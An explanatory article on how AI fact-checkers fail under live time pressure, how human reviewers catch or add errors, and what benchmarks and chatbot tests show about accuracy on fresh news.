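# Errors of AI fact-checkers under time pressure and how human reviewers catch them

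## How an AI fact-checker works and what its human reviewer does

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) defines fact-checking as assessing whether a written or spoken claim is true. An AI fact-checker automates some or all of this work. It takes a factual claim, looks for evidence, and produces a verdict such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", or a short corrective note. Some systems publish the result directly, and others send it first to a reviewer, a person who approves, changes or rejects it. Squash, from the Duke Reporters' Lab, and the system in *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) were built for live speech. In a live setting, both the result and the reviewer's decision have to arrive within seconds or minutes.

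### One claim, from microphone to screen

Suppose a governor running for re-election says in a televised debate, "Violent crime went up under my opponent, and since I took over it's down fifteen percent." This section follows the claim in the second half of that sentence.

A speech-recognition model first turns the audio into text, a short stretch at a time. The checker in *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026), which covers spoken claims about traffic law and allergies, ends a stretch after a pause of 3.5 seconds or at 35 words. If the model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the system will check a claim the speaker didn't make. A cut in the wrong place can also separate "it's down fifteen percent" from the crime that "it" refers to. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* that the type of transcription error matters as well as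 the average number, since a garbled name can misdirect the whole search. Researchers can measure the effect of transcription errors by running the same checker on a machine transcript and a clean one, with the same labels and evidence. *TRILOGUE* (2026), a benchmark of spoken dialogue in three languages, includes this comparison.

Meanwhile, another model identifies who is talking. Every half second, LiveFC takes the last five seconds of audio, estimates which voices are active, and compares them with the voices it has stored. If a voice is different enough from all of these, LiveFC labels it as a new speaker. The labels are less reliable when debaters talk over each other. If the governor's line is attributed to the opponent, "since I took over" refers to a different year, and a true claim may well become a false one.

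Most of what people say in a debate needs no check, so a classifier has to pick out the sentences that do. LiveFC first has a language model rewrite each sentence so that it can stand alone, as in "Violent crime in the state has fallen 15 percent since the governor took office in January 2023." The model replaces pronouns with what they refer to and adds dates. Rewriting can also change the claim, so Forcha and colleagues send the raw transcript to their claim detector. They can probably skip the rewriting because people tend to state a traffic rule in full, while debaters often use "it" and "they".

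The classifier can also miss a claim. Chun and colleagues point out that a detector that treats each sentence as one claim will miss claims that speakers build over several turns, and that a plain transcript loses a speaker's sarcasm or emphasis.

An AI fact-checker can find evidence in two ways. The quicker one is to look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, which Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, list among the steps where software can help. This is close to how fact-checking usually works, since Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes most of it as rehashing older work. The risk is a wrong match. An article about the governor's record on property crime looks much like one about violent crime, and an article from 2024 may rest on figures that have since changed.

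The other way to find evidence is a fresh search. LiveFC breaks the claim into questions and sends them to web search engines, Wikipedia and an index of scholarly articles. It also searches about 280,000 past fact-checks, then ranks all the results. The results may not include the document that would settle the claim, or last year's crime report may rank above this year's.

A model then compares the claim with the evidence. In LiveFC, the model labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, and the majority label becomes the verdict. Several articles that repeat an old figure can outvote one page with the new figure. The model can also misread good evidence. For example, the report may show a 15 percent fall in murders and a much smaller fall in violent crime overall, and the model may confuse the two.

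Forcha and colleagues try to limit misreading by having the model compare the claim with a rule in small steps. The model restates the claim as a plain rule, selects one of the legal or medical rules returned by the search, quotes the deciding words, and marks the two statements as "same", "different" or "unrelated". Ordinary program code then converts that mark into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". "Not covered" means that the rules found do not settle the claim, not that the claim is false. LiveFC's verdict model has no third label because an earlier stage should already have removed unrelated passages, but any that remain are still counted as votes on the claim.

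The two designs reflect different views of how harmful mistakes are. Forcha and colleagues define a "serious error" as calling a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. Avoiding such errors is their first objective, and finding as many claims as possible is only their fourth. This ranking seems right for a tool that somebody might consult during a traffic stop. A newsroom with a human reviewer might accept more errors to get more verdicts, provided that the reviewer removes the errors.

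The fact-checker then writes an explanation, usually a sentence or two with a link, but the source may not support the verdict. The model can also invent a reference. Forcha and colleagues prevent invented references by letting the model choose only from rules that the search returned, though it can still choose the wrong one. A correct verdict can also have a bad source, and a careful reviewer who opens the link might then reject the verdict.

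Finally, the screen shows the claim, the speaker, the verdict and the link, and in some systems a confidence score. A wrong verdict may appear with a high score or confident wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but treats this as plausible and untested. The screen may also stay empty when a check was due, because the classifier missed the claim or a cautious system withheld its verdict. A viewer cannot tell this from the empty screen that follows an accurate claim.

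### What the deadline takes away

With more time, a machine can run more searches, read more documents and check the same claim repeatedly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had their fact-checking model work through each sentence fifty times, discarded the runs with malformed output, and took the most common verdict. A live system with enough hardware could make fifty attempts in parallel, but it can't as easily shorten a chain of searches in which each result suggests the next query. Caulfield, who had no live deadline, left an AI agent to check 82 photographs overnight and read the results in the morning.

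More hardware cannot help an AI fact-checker when the evidence has not been published yet. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) covers claims less than 24 hours old, for which evidence is sparse and still changing. If a debate takes place on Tuesday and the state releases its crime figures on Thursday, the best available verdict on Tuesday may be "not enough evidence", and even a verdict that fitted the evidence on Tuesday may need correcting by Friday. Researchers should also account for timing when they test such systems. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that could search only documents from before the claim. Without that restriction, a test can include evidence that no live checker could have had, such as a journalist's later article on the same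 claim.

Time pressure limits the human reviewer more than the AI. According to Arya and colleagues, professional fact-checkers normally consult several primary sources, such as official statistics, interview experts, and take the draft through an editorial process. One verdict can take them hours or days, while a reviewer at a live debate might have twenty seconds. TrueMedia, a Georgetown University project that analyses suspect media and text, promises on its *Tools* page that a human checks every decision a model makes, but this could mean anything from investigating the claim anew to clicking to approve the model's decision.

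With twenty seconds, a reviewer can read the explanation and compare it with what they remember. With a minute or so, they can open the link and look for the number. An independent search takes longer, but it is often the only way to find a newer report that the machine missed. Claims also queue up while the reviewer works. If one arrives every thirty seconds and takes two minutes to check properly, then after ten minutes twenty claims have arrived and the reviewer has dealt with five.

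The errors differ a good deal in what it takes to notice them:

| Error | What the reviewer must do to notice it |
|---|---|
| Misheard words, or the wrong speaker | Remember the line or replay the recording |
| A claim that changed in the rewriting | Compare the rewritten claim with the original words |
| A missed claim | Follow the debate itself, since the screen shows nothing |
| A wrong match with an earlier fact-check | Open the earlier article and compare its subject and date |
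| Missing or outdated evidence | Search independently |
| Misread evidence | Read the passage and enough of the text around it |
| A source that does not support the verdict | Open the source |
| A wrong verdict with high confidence | Set the score aside and make one of the checks above |
| Silence where a check was due | Notice the gap and start a check by hand |

A better review screen can make some of these cases quicker to check. Chun and colleagues propose pairing each explanation with a labelled audio clip of three to ten seconds, so the reviewer can replay the line with one click. The clips don't help with rows that require a search.

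### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Long before language models, psychologists called part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output too readily. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments that included simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without verifying it, or even despite contrary information in front of them. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

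In the debate, a reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving "inaccurate" when the linked table plainly shows a 15 percent fall. The second kind, an omission error, happens when the opponent misstates the budget, the system flags nothing, and the reviewer, who has been watching the queue instead of the stage, lets it pass. Omission errors are easy to overlook in the statistics because the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that a reviewer corrects, excludes claims that never received a verdict.

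A related term is complacency, which means becoming less attentive to a machine one is supposed to monitor. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, and links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A reviewer who has to listen to a debate, read verdicts and keep a queue moving is in a similar situation.

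To measure how automation bias affects accuracy, researchers need to compare reviewers who see the AI's verdict with similar reviewers who work alone. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with the AI's help than without it on the items the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI gets ten claims wrong. Reviewers working alone judge six of the ten correctly, and reviewers who see the AI's verdict judge four correctly. The second group would have made about four mistakes without the AI, so only the two extra mistakes count as over-reliance, even though all six look like deference to the AI.

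The same paper defines under-reliance as still answering wrongly on items where the AI was right. This definition has no unaided baseline, so it includes both people who considered the AI's answer and rejected it and people who never looked at it. The two measures are therefore not exact opposites. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises older human-factors research, which uses the blunter terms "misuse" and "disuse" and often attributes disuse to false alarms. For example, a reviewer who has rejected three bad alerts in a row may reject the fourth without reading it.

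A confidence score is supposed to show how likely a verdict is to be right, and therefore how much a reviewer should rely on it. Some systems prompt the model for a number. Jain and colleagues instead use the share of valid runs that agree with the most common verdict, so 40 out of 50 gives 80 percent. Either score is useful only to the extent that it matches actual accuracy, a match researchers call calibration.

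If a well-calibrated system gives five verdicts, each with 80 percent confidence, about four should be right. The actual number can easily differ because five is a small sample. If each verdict independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, exactly four will be right 41 percent of the time, all five 33 percent of the time, and three or fewer the remaining 26 percent. One evening's debate therefore gives a newsroom little evidence of whether its system is calibrated.

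Calibration also doesn't show which of the five verdicts is wrong. A system that gave every verdict a score of 80 percent and was right 80 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a hurried reviewer decide which link to open. For the scores to help, wrong verdicts must have lower scores than right ones.

The same difficulty is central to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people, usually with help from AI, supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean just covering a large number of inputs. The live reviewer is a small, concrete example, since they must judge a claim faster than they could establish whether it is true. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit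 in AI training, where people under time pressure make errors of judgement that developers then train into the next system.

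## When a quick human review removes more errors than it adds

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Whether a reviewer has that impact on an AI fact-checker's errors can be partly calculated. Suppose the system gives only two verdicts, "accurate" and "inaccurate", so changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. The net change in errors then depends on the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false overturn rate f, which is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly changes.

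The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the wrong verdicts and changes a share f of the right ones to wrong, so the error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. This is lower than the error rate before review, e, only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 verdicts, the AI gets 10% wrong (e), and the reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts (c) but also changes 5% of the right ones (f). The reviewer therefore corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors and adds 45 by changing some of the 900 right verdicts. This leaves 105 errors, compared with 100 without a reviewer.

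A quick review removes more errors than it adds when c/f exceeds (1 − e)/e, where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, f is the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and e is the AI's error rate. This threshold is 9 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 49 when it is wrong 2% of the time. It is harder to find a reviewer who improves on a more accurate AI, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right verdicts to spoil.

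| AI error rate | c/f must exceed | Highest f a reviewer with c = 40% can afford | Errors per 1,000 before and after review (c = 40%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% | 200 → 160 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% | 100 → 105 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% | 50 → 78 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.8% | 20 → 61 |

A catch rate of 40% is not unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The rate also depends on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

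Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove another form of the same condition, that reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on that set. Their machine predicted when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They calculated a break-even reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and when they varied the reviewer's accuracy, review began to raise overall accuracy at a point between 90% and 95%.

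A reviewer can change both c and f without getting any better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal-detection task, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this approach to AI overseers. It defines sensitivity as how well the overseer distinguishes flawed from sound work, and the criterion as how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting something. A more suspicious reviewer needs less evidence, and so catches more errors but also spoils more right verdicts.

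In the textbook version of this model, the reviewer from the example could demand more evidence until f fell to 1%, which would lower c to about 17%. They would correct 17 errors, fewer than half as many as before, but add only 9, leaving 92 errors instead of 105. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, though, the same reviewer could reduce the total by at most about 0.1 errors per 1,000 verdicts.

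### Sixty claims and twenty reviews

If an AI fact-checker issues 60 verdicts in an hour of debate and each review takes three minutes, one person can review 20 of them in that hour. With an error rate of 10%, six of the 60 verdicts are wrong, and a random sample of 20 will include two of these errors on average. The reviewer from the example would then correct an average of 0.8 errors and add 0.9.

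Now suppose that an editor can spot the riskier verdicts, perhaps from the topic, the small number of sources or the AI's low confidence (the basis of confidence-based routing), and picks 20 that include five of the six errors. The same reviewer now corrects two errors and adds 0.75. A reviewer who caught every error in a random 20 would also correct two, but would add 0.9 at the same false overturn rate. In this example, choosing the claims well reduces errors slightly more than catching every error in a random sample.

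*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates reviews in the US food-assistance programme, reports a similar result. The simulated AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. Lowering one rate to 60% had almost the same effect as lowering the other. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors either way. When some unflagged cases also got an ordinary review, 25 reached it with the lower flagging rate and 24 with the lower correction rate. Ordinary review can also find types of error that the AI never flags, so a newsroom has reason to keep a few of its 20 reviews for verdicts that look safe.

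When the number of reviews is fixed, Yu and colleagues' rule ranks cases by expected benefit, which is the chance that the machine is wrong times the harm of that error, minus the downsides of review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. The reviewer should stop when the expected benefit reaches zero, even if time remains. Each further case offers no more benefit than the one before, so a second reviewer usually adds less than the first.

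The time spent on each claim also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each additional minute finds less than the one before. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, Lijo's illustrative figure, a three-minute check finds it 45% of the time and a one-minute check 18% of the time. Spending one minute on each of the 60 claims would then catch 1.1 errors, while spending three minutes on each of a random 20 would catch 0.9. But reviewing all 60 also gives the reviewer more chances to change a right verdict to a wrong one, which Lijo's model leaves out. At an f of 5%, 60 reviews would add 2.7 errors, compared with 0.9 for 20 reviews.

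### Why rare errors are easy to miss

So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however rare they are. Research on visual search suggests that the reviewer would catch a smaller share when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the founding experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

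Researchers have suggested that people who seldom find a target stop looking sooner or want more evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues point to boredom in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). They had 60 people look for a T among Ls over 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

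Checking a verdict and its link differs from searching a field of letters, but people show a similar pattern when they judge news. In Orchinik (2024), *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, people who saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines made more errors, and quicker ones, on whichever type was rarer. Studies of people who monitor machines point the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

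Showing reviewers the machine's reasoning may not stop them from accepting its errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle for each mission, with advice from a system that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. More detail about the system's calculations stopped people from rejecting too much of the 65% system's good advice, but not from accepting the 90% system's bad advice.

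The ratio c/f doesn't necessarily fall as errors get rarer. A reviewer who wants more evidence before rejecting a verdict will also spoil fewer right ones, so f may fall along with c. But when an AI's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, the ratio a reviewer needs to remove more errors than they add rises more than fivefold, and none of this research suggests that reviewers improve in that way by themselves.

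Several obvious remedies for missed targets have failed in visual search, including forced delays and feedback on which parts of the display a person had not looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering 50 displays with a known target among 250 ordinary ones and telling people after each planted display where the target was. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms.

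A newsroom could plant known wrong verdicts in the review queue in the same way. However, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planted misquotations might not help a reviewer notice outdated statistics. With one planted case for every five real ones, planted cases would also take up about three of the hour's 20 reviews.

### What makes a check worth the effort

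Reviewers can also miss errors because they choose not to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. They can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer or accept it, and accepting takes no effort. On this account, rare errors are a problem even for an attentive reviewer, because each check takes the same effort but is less likely to find one.

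Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer. They accepted more if the route came as written directions, and fewer if a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

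Lijo expresses the same trade-off as a threshold error rate. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a worker who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking a more accurate AI, so about 0.85% of finished pieces of work still contain an error. Cutting the time needed to find an error from five minutes to one lowers the threshold to 0.17%, and fewer errors get through. Lijo tested parts of the model, but only on an AI reviewer. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, that reviewer missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

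*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze does this, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model usually doesn't, because it shows how the model reached its answer but not whether the answer is right.

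Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In five, they judged that the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 seemed to show the same gain, but people in those three did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

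In fact-checking, a link to the right row of a crime table helps a reviewer in much the same way as the route drawn through the maze. A claim that a state has the lowest crime rate in the country is harder to check, because the reviewer needs the figures for every other state too. Fok and Weld make the same point with a maze that has three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. Seeing the routes to all three exits should help someone check the answer, while seeing only one hardly helps.

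### Misleading sources and shared mistakes

A source can be quick to open and still mislead. In the maze experiments, every wrong suggestion came with a route that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the error. But a wrong fact-check may correctly quote a real crime table that a newer one has replaced. The reviewer opens the link, finds the number and approves the verdict, probably with more confidence than before. If half of the wrong verdicts have sources like this, a reviewer who only opens links can catch at most half of the errors.

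This limits the verifiability argument more than it refutes it. Fok and Weld's example of a useful text excerpt is one from a trusted source that answers a factual question, and they warn that an AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a related point about legal drafting, that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. Citations seem to help when the file already contains most of what matters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court filings who had an AI assistant with citations were about five percentage points more accurate than those without it, and 24% to 34% faster. A claim in a debate, however, can depend on a report that the reviewer hasn't been given.

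The reviewer may also be wrong about the same claims as the AI, for example because both rely on an old figure that is often repeated. Suppose that each, working alone, would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and that the reviewer investigates only the claims on which they disagree and always settles those correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about ten claims, and only those errors remain. If half of their errors coincide, 50 remain. If all of them coincide, the two never disagree and all 100 remain. The reviewer's accuracy without the AI is 90% in all three cases, so a newsroom can't work out the catch rate from it.

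Jain and colleagues give two reasons why combining AI and human ratings worked in their study, one of which is that people and AI make partly different errors. The errors of different AI systems also overlap only in part. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that people can catch some of the errors that AI systems miss, although the two studies used very different tasks.

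### Unequal harms and withheld verdicts

The break-even condition counts every error equally. In the first example, the reviewer removed 40 errors and added 45, but the review is still worthwhile if the removed errors are on average at least an eighth more harmful than the added ones. They could easily be, if most of the removed errors were true statements that the screen had called false and most of the added errors were exaggerations that the reviewer let pass.

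Which verdicts to review also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, an all-clear is then worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a warning only if the chance is above 33%. A newsroom might likewise need different thresholds for "accurate" and "inaccurate" verdicts. It might also need to measure separately how often reviewers catch errors in each, since the AI code auditors that Liu and Gao tested accepted false assurances more readily than false alarms.

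*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for the cost of the reviewer's time. Under its rule, review is better than immediate acceptance only if the chance that the AI is right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance of an error after review, k is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If review would cut the error rate from 10% to 6%, it is worthwhile only when it costs less than 4% of the loss from an error. The rule leaves out delay in the queue, which matters in a live debate because a correct verdict may arrive after the speakers have moved to another topic. Neither this rule nor the break-even condition covers claims that the AI never flagged.

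The condition also assumes that the reviewer must choose between two verdicts. Suppose the reviewer in the first example can withhold a doubtful verdict instead of reversing it. They withhold 40 wrong verdicts and 45 right ones, and the newsroom publishes the other 915, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate among published verdicts falls from 10% to 6.6%, although the reviewer is no better at telling right from wrong than before. However, the audience never sees the 45 correct verdicts that the reviewer withheld.

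## Tests of AI fact-checkers working alone and at speed

The value of a quick human review depends heavily on how many of the AI's verdicts are wrong. Researchers estimate this mainly by running a system under a time limit on claims that fact-checkers have already judged, or by putting questions to public chatbots and checking the answers. The failure rates range from under 5% to about 80%, partly because the tests count different things as failures.

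### What a system leaves out to save time

In a simple checker, finding the evidence can take most of the time. In *FlashCheck*, Nanekhan and colleagues (2025) shortened this step for a checker that gets its evidence from Wikipedia. They first discarded more than half of Wikipedia's sentences, keeping those that a claim-detection model marked as factual or that had a citation. Then they compressed the search index, which stores a list of numbers for each passage that a computer uses to compare the passage's meaning with the claim's. The index shrank from 9.7 gigabytes to about 0.7.

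Nanekhan and colleagues tested their method on 281 claims from a 2024 US presidential debate. On an ordinary processor, it cut the time per claim from 695 to 203 milliseconds, a 3.4-fold speed-up, and they report no significant drop in performance. Most of the gain came from compression. A check took 228 milliseconds with a compressed index of all of Wikipedia, and discarding half of the sentences saved another 25.

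Most of the obvious risk lies in those 25 milliseconds. The claim-detection model can discard the one sentence that would settle a claim, and the citation rule can discard a sentence whose source appears only after the next one. The verdict model was trained on a dataset with just two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a true claim that lost its evidence would probably get the same label as a false one. The copy of Wikipedia dated from 1 January 2024, so a candidate's claim about that summer's inflation figures would have failed however fast the search was. Half a second hardly matters to a reviewer with twenty seconds per claim, but it matters more to a newsroom that wants to run the checker on a cheap computer.

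The AVeriTeC shared task, a competition on real claims that fact-checking organisations have already judged, allows much more time. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which each system had an average of 60 seconds per claim, one graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and only models with public weights. The test set had 1,000 claims and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The winning score was 33.17%.

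This doesn't mean that the winner got two-thirds of its verdicts wrong. A verdict scores only if it is right and the evidence behind it also passes a threshold, for which a language model judges how much of the human annotators' evidence the system has recovered. A right verdict with thin evidence therefore scores nothing. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, reprint the results under both this rule and the 2024 rule, which compared evidence by its wording:

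| System | Seconds per claim | Score, 2025 rule | Score, 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU (winner) | 54 | 33% | 41% |
| HUMANE | 29 | 27% | 45% |
| yellow flash | 32 | 25% | 16% |
| FZIGOT | 19 | 24% | 46% |
| EFC | 7 | 20% | 49% |
| checkmate | 22 | 20% | 38% |
| Organisers' baseline | 34 | 20% | 50% |

The baseline ranks first under one rule and joint last under the other. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 63% won the 2024 competition, but that score was calculated under the older rule, so the drop to 33% doesn't show that systems got worse. Scores for the verdict alone are higher than either. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists several earlier systems, most with larger models, that gave the right verdict on 70% to 75% of the development claims. The stricter rule is probably more informative for a hurried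 reviewer, because a right verdict with poor evidence is hard to confirm in a minute.

The slowest system won, but the table is weak evidence of how much extra time helps, since the teams also used different models and search methods. To stay under the time limit, the winning system, built by Ullrich and Drchal, searches only once, finds 40 passages, and keeps ten that are close to the claim but different from one another. A mid-sized model then reads these with the surrounding text, about 33 pages in all, and writes its questions, answers and verdict in one go. Ullrich and Drchal credit their success mainly to reading long passages instead of single sentences. Letting the model reason at length first raised the score on the development claims only from 41% to 42%, and they recommend turning this off to save time.

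A system that searches only once cannot use what it finds in one document to look for another. This one also did not search the live web, because the organisers had collected about 1,000 articles for each claim in advance. The competition therefore tests speed, but not whether a system can check a claim that nobody has written about yet.

### Questions about the same day's news

Public chatbots search the live web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on fresh news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They collected BBC reports in six languages every day for two weeks in February 2026, had a language model turn the reports into 2,100 questions with five options each, and put every question to all six chatbots, typically within a day of the report's publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5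 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best chatbots would probably score higher now.

The multiple-choice format makes the scores too high, because a chatbot that has found only half of the story can often rule out the wrong options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Using BBC news also makes the test easier, since search engines index the BBC well and other outlets repeat its facts.

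Accuracy was lowest in Hindi for every chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives the error rate of the five stronger chatbots as about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language shipping site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made such substitutions more common.

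A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to fact-checking, which requires judging claims rather than answering questions. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each question so that it rested on a false premise. For example, the BBC had reported a finding by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation and included "53%" among the options, but the correct choice was "insufficient information". The four chatbots in this experiment had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. On the altered questions, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, slightly above the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

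Politicians often make claims like these, attaching the wrong source or year to a real number. But each chatbot was tested on only 100 altered questions, all in English and all made in the same way, and Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive. They also counted how often each chatbot pointed out the false detail, regardless of its final answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 78% of the time and Grok 4 only 59%, although Grok 4 gave more right answers. For a human reviewer who reads the explanation, the chatbot that points out the false detail may be more useful even when its answer is wrong.

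### Search errors and reasoning errors

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers to the 2,100 original questions, about 12% of all their answers. Three language models sorted these by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 33% it had found a source on the right topic with different details, like the shipping site. About 19% were reasoning errors in a broad sense, in which the chatbot overrode good evidence with its own beliefs, attached a fact to the wrong person, misread the article, mixed up dates, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed". The remaining 9% were badly formatted answers. These shares are uncertain because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, but the two kinds of search failure far outnumber the rest.

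When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search for the questions on US and Canadian news, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a study in which researchers asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models did better when the researchers supplied selected evidence.

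A better model would fix only some of the search failures. It might write better queries and choose better among the results, but it couldn't read pages that its crawler isn't allowed to open. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations also blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

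A search can also turn up a page written to mislead. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. A reviewer who opened either link would have found the number there, because the source itself was misleading.

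### When no reliable source exists yet

In the BBC test, a published article always contained the answer. In the first hours of a war or disaster, there may be no such article. An error of recency is a firm verdict given at that stage that later proves wrong. Better search won't prevent these errors, but waiting might, or using a system that withholds verdicts more readily.

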